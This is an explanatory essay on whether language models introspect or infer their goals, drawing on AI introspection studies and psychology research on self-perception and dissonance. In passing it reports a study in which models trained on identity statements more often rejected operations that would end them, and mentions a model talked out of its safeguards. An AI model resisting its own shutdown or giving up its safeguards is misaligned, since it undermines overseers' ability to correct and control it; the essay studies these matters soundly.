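# Do language models infer their own goals from their behavior, or introspect them?

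## What is the difference between inferring a goal and introspecting it?

Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When someone asks an assistant about its aims, values or reasons, it usually answers as fluently as it would any other question. Such an answer is a self-report, which is anything a person or a model says about their own goals, preferences, reasons or inner states. Reliable self-reports would be very useful, because asking a model about its goals takes much less work than analyzing its internal workings. How reliable a self-report is depends a good deal on how the model arrived at it.

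Suppose a shopping assistant is helping a customer furnish a kitchen. During the conversation, it compares ten pairs of appliances and recommends the cheaper one nine times. The customer then asks what it cares about most when choosing, and it truthfully answers "price". The assistant could have arrived at this answer in at least five ways, most of which don't involve examining its own inner workings.

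### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A full answer takes hundreds of these steps. At each step, the model can read the text in its context window, which includes the assistant's own earlier replies. So when the customer's question arrives, the model can read the assistant's nine recommendations of cheap options.

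A language model computes with two sets of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, often many billions of them, and they stay the same throughout a conversation. The activations are the intermediate results the model computes from a particular text using its weights, so they differ from text to text. A preference that lasts from one conversation to the next must come from the weights, unless someone writes it into each conversation. To affect a choice, it must also affect the activations when the model makes that choice.

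In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Later training, on example dialogues and ratings of the model's answers, turns the model into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching the model to simulate many characters, and later training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. Experimenters can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on chosen examples, for instance to give it a new preference.

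"Goal" and "preference" need a meaning that takes nothing for granted about minds. For a model they can mean a stable pattern in its choices together with whatever in the model produces that pattern, with no claim about experience. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, give this a numerical form. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, one of whom was always choosing between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and every character had an attribute weight between −100 and +100 for each of them (these have nothing to do with the weights of the network). The character took the option *o* with the higher score:

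score(*o*) = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *w*₅*o*₅

Here *o*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, put on a common scale, and *w*ᵢ is the attribute weight. Suppose the kitchen assistant's weights are −80 for price, +20 for capacity and 0 for everything else. A refrigerator with a price of 0.3 and a capacity of 0.4 scores −16, a larger one with 0.7 and 0.9 scores −38, and the assistant recommends the smaller one. Someone who sees enough of these choices can estimate the attribute weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Plunkett and colleagues measured their models' preferences this way. "Price" is then a true self-report if price has the largest attribute weight in absolute size.

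### Five routes to "price"

The assistant may be reading an inner state. In that case, whatever in its activations makes price heavily influence its recommendations also causes the word "price" to appear in its answer. A self-report is grounded when the process it describes also causes the report.

The model may instead be inferring its goal from the conversation. Its recommendations are in the context window, and any reader would draw the same conclusion from them. This is self-inference, which means concluding what one wants from one's own observable behavior, by means an outside observer could also use. Self-perception theory in psychology holds that people often learn their own attitudes this way.

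A model may also answer from a self-description it stored during training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what rewarding misbehavior does to models with a trained character, includes a prompt for generating training documents that describe one named assistant. The documents must cover its values and its "preferences or behaviors", without inventing any that the written specification lacks. A model trained on many pages about a thrifty assistant with its own name can recall that description like any other fact. Training could also instill a self-description that nobody wrote down. Plunkett and colleagues allow that fine-tuning on choices may, as a side effect, have left their models disposed to report the matching preferences.

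A model's description of itself can also match its behavior because learning the description helped shape the behavior. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on statements about what they are, for example that they are their weights or that they are one running instance. The training text contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Afterwards, the models more often rejected operations that would end the thing they had learned to identify with, by 45 percentage points for weights and 52 for the instance.

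A model could give the same answer from general knowledge of assistants. It learns from training that assistants tend to recommend good value, so "price" is a sensible guess about any of them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, show how easily such a guess can be mistaken for self-knowledge. They showed models the exact test questions from nine evaluations and asked them to predict their own behavior. The predictions correlated with the behavior at 0.24. When they asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28.

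The last route is for the model to simulate making the choice again. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, call this self-simulation and consider it a natural hypothesis about how a model might predict its own behavior. The model would internally compute its response, then work out the property that the question is about. The kitchen assistant might compute that it would pick the cheaper of two refrigerators, then answer "price". The real preference affects this answer because it decides the simulated choice, but the model still infers "price" from that choice, as an observer would.

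### Competing definitions of introspection

Researchers agree that a lucky guess from general knowledge is not introspection. They disagree about much else, and the loosest current definition would count even a model inferring its goals from its own behavior.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" account, in which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In the paper's first example, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included having "read the poem aloud several times". Gemini cannot read aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to mimicry of human writers. The second example involves sampling temperature, a setting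 *T* that controls how random the output is. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z*ᵢ, the software draws that token with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), so a lower *T* favors the most likely tokens more strongly. A model has no direct access to *T*, but Gemini, running at a low temperature, observed that its recent replies had been consistent and correctly concluded that the setting was low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature shaped the text in the context window and Gemini based its estimate on that text.

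By the same reasoning, the kitchen assistant would be introspecting whenever it reread its own recommendations, and there would be no difference between inferring a goal and introspecting it.

The philosopher Daria Zakharova objects to this step. In *Missing the Subject*, she compares Gemini to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then judges from its style whether the writer was anxious or confident. The person may well be right, but could judge a stranger's paragraph just as well. She argues that inference from past behavior falls short of introspection even on a lightweight view. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish lend some support, since their similarly liberal definition excludes a scientist who works out their own mental states from behavioral data. Comșa and Shanahan's wording has no such exclusion, though, and they acknowledge that the context window mediates the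 link. Zakharova's standard is much stricter. Someone who feels hungry cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is somebody else, but when a model judges a temperature from text, it is always an open question whose text it is. She also holds that current models lack the persisting subject that introspection requires. If so, no experiment on their self-reports could show introspection, though researchers would still need to distinguish the routes by which models produce those reports.

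Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the sleeper then wakes, reads the thermometer and announces that they have a fever. The report is accurate and has the right causal history, but the person has not introspected. The replacement definition in the paper requires privileged access, meaning knowledge of oneself that an outsider with the same observable evidence does not have. Under this definition, introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

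Song and colleagues then reran the temperature test on four OpenAI and Google models, at settings from 0 to 2, and varied the request. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence, whatever the true setting. In a second study, the models judged temperatures for their own sentences and for those of other models, and did no better than chance on either. The models dated from mid-2025, and Song and colleagues leave open that larger or better ones could introspect. The result is still a problem for the lightweight definition, because the reports are nearly worthless even though temperature causally affects them.

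Binder and colleagues say that a model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably doesn't count, since the training data or the prompt likely contains it. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could be introspective if M1 received no corrections on such problems, but if it received many, M2 could draw the same conclusion from them. The definition doesn't restrict how M1 arrives at the fact, so self-simulation counts. In their experiments, M2 had examples of M1's behavior instead of all its training data, which they assume is roughly equivalent for the task.

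Four criteria make up the definition in Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may say so only because of its training, without inspecting its architecture.
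- Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's own earlier output. A model that notices from its strange replies that someone has talked it out of its safeguards does not meet this criterion.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state before putting it into words. If an experimenter stimulates the neurons behind the word "love", a model may begin "I am thinking about" and then merely give in to the pull of the word.

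Lindsey tests whether a model's reports are grounded through concept injection, adding the internal pattern for a known concept to the model's activations and asking whether it notices. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same four criteria and adds that the injection leaves the visible input unchanged, so the report cannot have come from that input.

*Introspection in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against making internality a hard constraint, because that would confine introspection to a single forward pass (the one run of computation between the input text and the next token), and human thought has no such limit. Once a model has written something and read it back, direct knowledge and inference are hard to separate, but the post treats that as a weakness of measurement. This seems fair as a point about the concept, but it helps experimenters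 little, because a report that self-inference could equally explain is not evidence of introspection.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the strictest definition. It requires privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation that is about another of the model's representations. Singh and colleagues point out that every computation in a language model runs over internal states, but nobody thinks a model introspects when it classifies a film review as positive. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The alteration would cause these reports, and they could be accurate, but nothing in the system would represent the alteration as an alteration. They accept that some philosophers take all self-knowledge to be inferential. Their target is the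 stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect themselves.

These definitions differ most clearly on self-simulation. Singh and colleagues hold that it satisfies privileged access without requiring anything second-order. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as latent reasoning over a model's own policy (the rule that maps situations to responses). That definition seems to include a simulation that the model never writes out.

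For someone deciding whether to believe the answer "price", grounding matters more than second-order representation, because a grounded report changes when the preference changes, while a recalled description may stay the same after the preference is gone. The most useful definition of introspection for this question is therefore an accurate self-report that the inner state causes without relying on observed behavior. This definition excludes self-inference and leaves open whether the model represents its state as a state. Self-simulation is a borderline case, because the preference does cause the report, but through behavior that nobody observes.

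### Why a correct answer does not reveal its route

All five routes lead to the same answer. The assistant favors cheap appliances, its record shows this preference, its training documents may describe it, and most assistants share it. When these sources all point to the same answer, a correct answer doesn't show which route the assistant used. An experimenter has to make the sources point to different answers, and there are four main ways to do that.

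One way to distinguish inference from introspection is to hide the model's past behavior from it. Plunkett and colleagues never put a model's choices and its reports in the same context window, so the model can't infer its goals from those choices. It could still arrive at its reports in other ways.

The experimenter can go further and falsify the record with a prefill, text placed in the transcript as if the model had produced it, in which the assistant recommends the expensive appliance every time. If the assistant now answers "quality", it seems to have inferred its goal from the transcript. But text in the context window also influences the assistant's next choice, so nine expensive recommendations may make it prefer quality for the rest of that conversation. Introspection would then lead to the answer "quality" too, so the experimenter has to check what the assistant goes on to choose.

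Another model can make the prediction from the same evidence. If it does equally well, the report is no evidence of privileged access. Even if it does worse, introspection may not be the reason. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that two models can differ in this way because they have different training data or learning biases. The comparison also depends on what the observer is allowed to do. Singh and colleagues note that an observer confined to a single conversation cannot recover the attribute weights in Plunkett's experiment, while one who can sample the model's choices can estimate them.

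The most direct test is to change a model's inner state without changing the record of its behavior. A report grounded in that state should change too, but it is hard to change only the state. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of fine-tuning a model to seek risk. The same training may also teach the model the fact "I am risk-seeking", which it would keep reporting even if it somehow lost its preference for risk. A change in the report after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the report is grounded in the state.

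Reading an inner state and simulating oneself should produce nearly the same results on all four tests. Asking a model for the exact size of each attribute weight may help to distinguish them, because a model that could only simulate itself would have to imagine many choices and fit the weights to them without writing anything down.

For an assistant that does favor cheap appliances, and with each manipulation working cleanly, the routes predict the following:

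| Route to "price" | Hide the record | Falsify the record | Let another model predict | Alter the inner state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an inner state | Still "price" | Still "price", if the preference itself has not moved | The other model does worse | The report changes with the state |
| Self-inference | The basis for the answer is gone | The report follows the false record | The other model does as well from the same record | No change until new choices enter the record |
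| Stored self-description | Still "price" | Still "price" | The other model does worse, unless it has the same description | No change, so the report becomes false |
| Generic knowledge of assistants | Still "price" | Still "price" | The other model does as well, even when the question is about assistants in general | No change, so the report becomes false |
| Self-simulation | Still "price", if the model can imagine a suitable choice | Still "price", unless the false record sways the imagined choice | The other model does worse, unless it chooses in much the same way | The report changes with the imagined choice |

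## Do people form their preferences by watching what they do?

The best-known account of self-inference in people is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 and put in its standard form in 1972. According to Bem, people come to know their attitudes, emotions and other inner states partly by inferring them from their own behavior and the circumstances around it. They rely on this inference to the extent that their inner cues are weak, ambiguous or uninterpretable, and to that extent they are in the same position as an outside observer. In one of Bem's examples, a man who is asked whether he likes brown bread replies that he guesses he does, because he is always eating it. A man with a violent toothache doesn't need to infer his pain from his behavior, because he feels it clearly.

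Bem proposed the theory as a rival to cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger had introduced in 1957. Festinger held that people find it unpleasant when two of their thoughts conflict, such as "I believe this" and "I just said the opposite", and that they often relieve the discomfort by changing what they believe. Both theories predict that attitudes will move toward behavior, but Festinger thought people change an attitude they already had to feel better, while Bem thought they may not have had much of an attitude to begin with and calmly work one out. Psychologists spent decades trying to tell the two theories apart, and the results of the largest experiment so far fit neither well.

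### One dollar or twenty

In Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, the prediction is that the more money people receive for saying something they don't believe, the less they will come to believe it. A large payment is a good reason to have said it, so it leaves less conflict to resolve. They treat the total dissonance as a function of

*D* / (*D* + *C*)

where *D* is the sum of the thoughts that conflict with the statement and *C* the sum of those that fit it, including any reward. To take made-up numbers, suppose that knowing the task was boring contributes 4 to *D*. If a small reward contributes 1 to *C*, the ratio is 0.8, and if a large reward contributes 12, it is 0.25.

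The experiment began with 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour filling a tray with 12 spools, emptying it and filling it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told the student that an assistant described the tasks to some participants beforehand as enjoyable. The assistant couldn't come that day, he said, and the next participant was already waiting. He offered the student either $1 or $20 (more than $200 in today's money) to stand in and to be on call in future. The student went next door and praised the tasks to a young woman, who was secretly working for the experimenters. When she said that a friend had found the experiment boring, most students assured her that it was very interesting. A control group did the same tasks without having to praise them.

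Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know each student's group asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group, significantly higher than in the other two. The students' wish to take part in a similar experiment followed the same pattern, though less reliably.

Extra effort by the $1 students, which might have led them to talk themselves into believing what they said, doesn't explain the result. Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know the payments scored the $20 students slightly higher on every measure, including persuasiveness. A bigger worry is that Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 students, seven of them from the $1 group, for reasons such as becoming suspicious, refusing the job or telling the woman the truth.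 Students who resist in these ways may also be the least likely to change their minds, and with only 20 left in each group, losing them could have affected the averages.

### The participant as an observer

Bem thought the same result could occur without any discomfort. He played people a recording of a man enthusiastically describing the peg-turning task, and told some of them that the man had been paid $1 and others that he had been paid $20. Those who were told $1 thought he had enjoyed the task more. The listeners knew nothing of his feelings, yet their judgments followed the same pattern as the students' ratings of themselves. Bem concluded that the students could have arrived at their ratings in the same way, by inferring their enjoyment from what they had said and how much they were paid.

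Bayes' rule shows why this is a sensible inference. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from either experiment. Suppose a student vaguely remembers the hour and, before considering what he said to the woman, gives a probability of 0.3 that he liked the tasks. If he liked them, the chance that he would praise them is 0.9, whatever the payment. If he did not like them, the chance is 0.2 for $1 and 0.8 for $20. The probability that he liked the tasks, given that he praised them, is then:

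- for $1: (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66
- for $20: (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

If he was paid a dollar, his praise is good evidence that he meant it, because few people would lie for so little. Most people would lie for twenty dollars, so that payment is enough to explain his praise, and his opinion stays about the same. This matches the experiment, in which the $20 group ended up close to the control group.

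The same calculation captures Bem's condition about inner cues. If the student clearly remembers being bored, he might start with a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.3. Praising the tasks for $1 then raises it only to about 0.08. Chaiken and Baldwin (1981) found something similar when they used questionnaires to lead people to recall either their environmentally friendly actions or their unfriendly ones. People whose views had been poorly defined described themselves as more pro-environment after recalling the friendly actions, while the descriptions of those with well-defined views hardly changed.

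Bem's listeners show that an outside observer could arrive at the students' answers, but the students themselves may have reached them another way. A student who felt uneasy about lying for a dollar might have given the same rating.

### Looking for the discomfort

One proposed test was to remind participants of their original attitude before asking for their current one. Dissonance theorists expected the reminder to increase attitude change by sharpening the conflict, while self-perception theorists expected it to reduce the change by strengthening the inner cue. Greenwald (1975) doubted that any test of this kind could decide between the two theories, because their predictions did not clearly contradict each other. For example, a reminder might also make the old attitude harder to give up, in which case a dissonance theorist could expect less change too.

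Testing for discomfort was more promising, because discomfort plays no part in self-perception theory. In an early study, C. K. Waterman had 77 male first-year students write an essay, some of them against their own opinion, and then do an easy task and a hard one. Those who had argued against their own opinion did better on the easy task and worse on the hard one than those who had written what they believed. People who are agitated for other reasons show the same pattern, so arguing against their own opinion had probably agitated these students.

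Zanna and Cooper (1974) tested whether the agitation affected participants' attitudes. Participants took a placebo pill before writing an essay against their own view. Some expected the pill to make them tense, some expected it to relax them, and the rest expected no effect. Among participants who felt free to refuse the essay, those who could blame their tension on the pill did not change their attitudes, and those who expected to feel relaxed changed the most. Self-perception theory cannot easily explain this, because the pill had no bearing on why participants had written the essay, and an observer should have drawn the same conclusion in each case.

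Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) then proposed that self-perception theory and dissonance theory apply to different cases. Participants defended in writing either a position they rejected or one that was more extreme than their own but still acceptable to them. Some could blame any tension they felt on something in their surroundings. This prevented attitude change among those who had defended a position they rejected, as dissonance theory predicts. Those who had defended an acceptable position changed their attitudes either way. Self-perception would then explain attitude change when people defend a position close to their own, where inner cues are vague, and dissonance would explain it when they defend one they reject.

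This division makes sense and many psychologists have adopted it, but it rests on very small samples. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists the sample sizes of 104 earlier experiments on essay writing and attitude change. Zanna and Cooper had ten people in each condition, and Fazio, Zanna and Cooper had eight.

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) turned the theories into software. They used Google's language model Gemma 2 to simulate participants, and had it work through a fixed series of steps before each action. In the Festinger version, the model listed the character's attitudes, beliefs and behavior, checked them for conflicts and resolved any that mattered. In the Bem version, the character only answered three questions about itself. Both versions reproduced the boring-task result and two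 other classic findings, while the same model without any of these steps showed no attitude change. Matyas and colleagues adjusted the scenarios by hand until the effects were stable, so the simulations are poor evidence about how people work. They do confirm the old difficulty that very different procedures can lead to the same behavior.

### Liking what one has chosen

Jack Brehm introduced another standard method, the free-choice paradigm, in 1956. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank the set again. On average, the chosen item rises and the rejected one falls, which psychologists call spreading. Dissonance theorists attribute this to discomfort over the rejected item's good points. A self-perception theorist would say that because the two items were nearly tied, people used their choice as evidence of which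 one they preferred.

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. People's rankings are a noisy measure of what they like, and their choices give further information about it. Sorting people by their choices therefore also sorts them by the preferences they already had.

Suppose 100 people each rank 15 posters, and all of them put poster A 7th and poster B 9th. Of these, 75 really prefer A by two places. The other 25 really prefer B by two places but ranked the two posters the wrong way round because they were rushing. (Chen and Risen report that about a quarter of participants typically choose the item they ranked lower.) Nobody's preferences change, and for simplicity, everyone chooses and ranks accurately from now on.

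- The 75 choose A and rank the posters 7th and 9th again. Their spreading is 0.
- The 25 choose B, then rank B 7th and A 9th. The chosen poster has risen two places and the rejected one has fallen two, so their spreading is +4.
- The average is (75 × 0 + 25 × 4) / 100 = +1.

An experimenter would conclude that choosing had changed people's preferences, but the 25 had merely corrected a mistake.

The usual control group does not solve the problem. Its members rank the posters twice without choosing, so the experimenter has to calculate how far A rises and B falls for everyone. With the same mix of people, the average is (75 × 0 + 25 × (−4)) / 100 = −1. In the choice group, experimenters commonly exclude the people who chose B, which leaves an average of 0. This exclusion again puts the choice group one place ahead.

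Chen and Risen also gave a general proof. It assumes that people's rankings are correct on average but imperfect, and that someone who prefers A to B will choose A more than half the time. Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is false as stated, although it holds in a particular case. The method still can't be trusted, because one example like the posters is enough to show that spreading can occur without a change of preference.

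Chen and Risen later avoided the flaw by having some participants rank the items twice before choosing. The rankings had already spread in favor of the items they later chose. This group provides a baseline. In the poster example it would also show a spreading of +1, so only spreading beyond that could be an effect of choosing. Another solution is a blind choice, in which people can't tell which option is which, so their pick can't reveal an existing preference. A third, used in experiments on choice blindness, is to mislead people about which option they chose.

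Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that spreading has also been found in blind choices and other designs that should be free of the flaw. So choosing probably does change preferences, though by less than the classic studies suggest. Blind choices are especially interesting for self-perception theory because they don't depend on an existing preference. People who come to prefer what they picked blindly therefore can't be discovering a preference they already had. If they are reasoning from their own behavior, they are treating an arbitrary act as evidence, and the preference they report afterwards is new.

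### The 2024 replication

After Festinger and Carlsmith, researchers mostly stopped varying the payment and instead varied how free people felt to refuse to write an essay against their own view. Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict that people who feel free to refuse will shift their views more toward what they wrote. In dissonance theory, this is because they have no outside excuse for writing the essay, so dissonance should be high. In self-perception theory, it is because a freely written essay is better evidence of what its writer thinks than one written under orders, which even people who disagree will write. Researchers have since used the same manipulation to test whether OpenAI's GPT-4o changes its stated views after writing an essay.

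Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction on a much larger scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries and chose the main analyses before collecting any data. They based the study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had ten people per group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

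In nearly all the laboratories, the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which students strongly opposed. Two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments in favor of the rise, supposedly for a university committee. In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was "completely up to you", asked for agreement and had the student sign a form. In the low-choice group, the experimenter just told the student to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the committee to consider. All the students then rated the fee rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

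| Average rating | For the fee rise, high choice | For the fee rise, low choice | Other policies, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline the essay (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Agreement with the rise afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in agreement, students who rated it twice | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

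The students in the high-choice group did feel freer, but the attitudes of the two groups that argued for the rise differed by only −0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Arguing for the rise did have an effect, leaving the high-choice group 0.26 standard deviations more favorable than the students who had written about other policies. But the average student still clearly opposed higher fees after arguing for them, and the group that never argued for the rise also became more favorable, by about half as much.

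Critics replied that the low-choice group had still felt too free. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2024) noted that the group's average rating of its freedom was close to the middle of the scale, so these students may have felt responsible enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues responded that nine earlier experiments had reported even higher figures for their low-choice groups, yet researchers had counted those results as support for the theory. Another group of critics reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who argued for the rise, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. This might reflect dissonance, but it might equally be that students with strong opinions both felt less free and were harder to persuade.

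The objection about perceived freedom is reasonable, so the replication does not refute either theory. But the earlier evidence is not strong enough to outweigh the result. The experiments that Sleegers and colleagues list averaged about 17 people per condition, and none was preregistered. None had the sample of about 86 people per condition needed to detect a typical effect in social psychology. The replication did not vary payment, so the evidence for the $1 and $20 result is still the original study of 60 students.

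It is less clear why arguing for the rise changed attitudes. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency alone may have been enough, as some newer versions of dissonance theory hold. They think the students' discomfort is evidence against self-perception. But the most uncomfortable students ended up the least favorable to the fee rise, and they found no sign that discomfort drove the change. They caution that they did not design the study to examine this.

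Another possible explanation is self-persuasion. A student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing, without feeling any conflict or inferring anything about their own views from having written them. This seems the simplest explanation, because both groups had to come up with the same kind of arguments and their opinions shifted by the same amount. If it is right, the content of the essays changed the students' minds, and they did not need to observe their own behavior.

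### Learning from one's own actions

Chen and Risen's criticism of the free-choice method is also an argument for Bem's view. Choices distort the method's results because they carry information about what people like, and the person choosing can use that information too. If someone ranks poster A above poster B but then notices that they are reaching for B, they have good reason to suspect that the ranking was wrong.

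The psychologist Fiery Cushman extended this idea in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). In Cushman's sense, people rationalize when they act, then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action reasonable, and finally adopt them as their own. Cushman argues that this can be a sound way to learn, even though the invented reasons did not produce the action. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms rather than deliberate reasoning. These sources often contain useful information that the person has never put into words. By working out what would justify an action, people can extract that information and use it in later decisions.

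For example, a cook might always boil kidney beans hard for ten minutes because that is how the family does it. When asked why, the cook supposes that undercooked beans make people ill. That was not the cook's reason for boiling them, but undercooked kidney beans do make people ill, and believing this could prevent a mistake the first time the cook uses a slow cooker. Desires can work the same way. A habit may have survived because it led to good results, and someone who comes to want those results can then pursue them by other means.

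Cushman explains how rationalization can be useful, but does not establish how often people do it. The argument also depends on the action having come from something worth learning from. A family recipe is usually a better guide than a blind pick between two posters or an essay that an experimenter requested. People would therefore need to discount actions that have an obvious outside cause, as the student in the illustrative calculation does with the $20. In the replication, students who were simply told to write the essay changed their attitudes as much as those who felt free to refuse. If they were learning about themselves from the essay, they made no allowance for having been told to write it.

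## Do people know why they chose what they chose?

People whose attitudes shift after they write an essay often do not notice the shift. In 1970, Bem and McConnell asked students who had just argued against their own view what they had thought a week earlier. The students' opinions had moved considerably, but they reported having held the new opinion all along. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) treats this as one of many signs that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On this account, people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly lead someone to choose as they did, and give that as the answer. This extends the suspicion in Bem's theory from how people learn what they want to how they learn why they chose it.

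### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people hold off on choosing the first items they see, as they might when shopping around.

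The stockings were identical, so a difference in quality cannot have decided the choice. But a shopper who says the last pair felt softest may be describing a real impression and be wrong only about what caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics who cite the stocking case have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers (in this case, Tide), from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason. They said things like "My mother uses Tide". Some of them may have been right. At these average rates, about half of the students who gave the expected answer after memorizing the pairs would have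 given it anyway, but the experiment can't show which ones.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor being tested. They also admit they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' explanations.

### Explanations and guesses

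The more important evidence is a comparison with observers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long job application for a post at a crisis center. Five details varied between readers: whether the applicant was described as attractive, as academically outstanding, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then stated how each detail had affected each judgment. Nisbett and Bellows calculated the actual effects by comparing readers who had seen a detail with those who had not. A separate group of observers, who did not read the application, said how, for example, learning that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

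| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

For intelligence, the readers described the effects almost perfectly, but so did the observers, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three judgments, the readers' reports were largely unrelated to the actual effects but closely matched the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same shared theories about what influences people. Those theories are accurate for intelligence because the culture has fairly clear rules about what should count as a sign of it. On this account, a guest who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there has asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, and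 has at most checked that no one they strongly dislike was present.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Some researchers now apply essentially the same requirement, privileged access, to language models.

### What the critics left standing

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller replied that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute, and had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also reanalyzed the job application data and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own processes. The original analysis is weak because it compares group averages and each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody could measure how the spilled coffee had affected any particular reader.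 If a reader knew that the coffee had put her off more than it would most people, her knowledge would not have shown up in the results.

The agreement between readers and observers is also ambiguous, because an observer who imagines reading the file may be drawing on real knowledge of how they make such judgments themselves. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues more generally that this kind of similarity is a confounded test. *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity* (Beauvois and Cambon, 1997) partially repeated the experiment and found the same lack of access in people who were forming an impression, but not in people who were memorizing the information.

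Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, blamed how the experimenters asked their questions. In their model, people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory, and can recall some of it later if the question helps them retrieve it. They cannot report what they never attended to, and if pressed, they infer an answer. Many of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed involved a delay, or a question that people could answer by theorizing. Others in effect asked participants why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met. Participants could not answer that from memory, because they had made no such comparison at the time.

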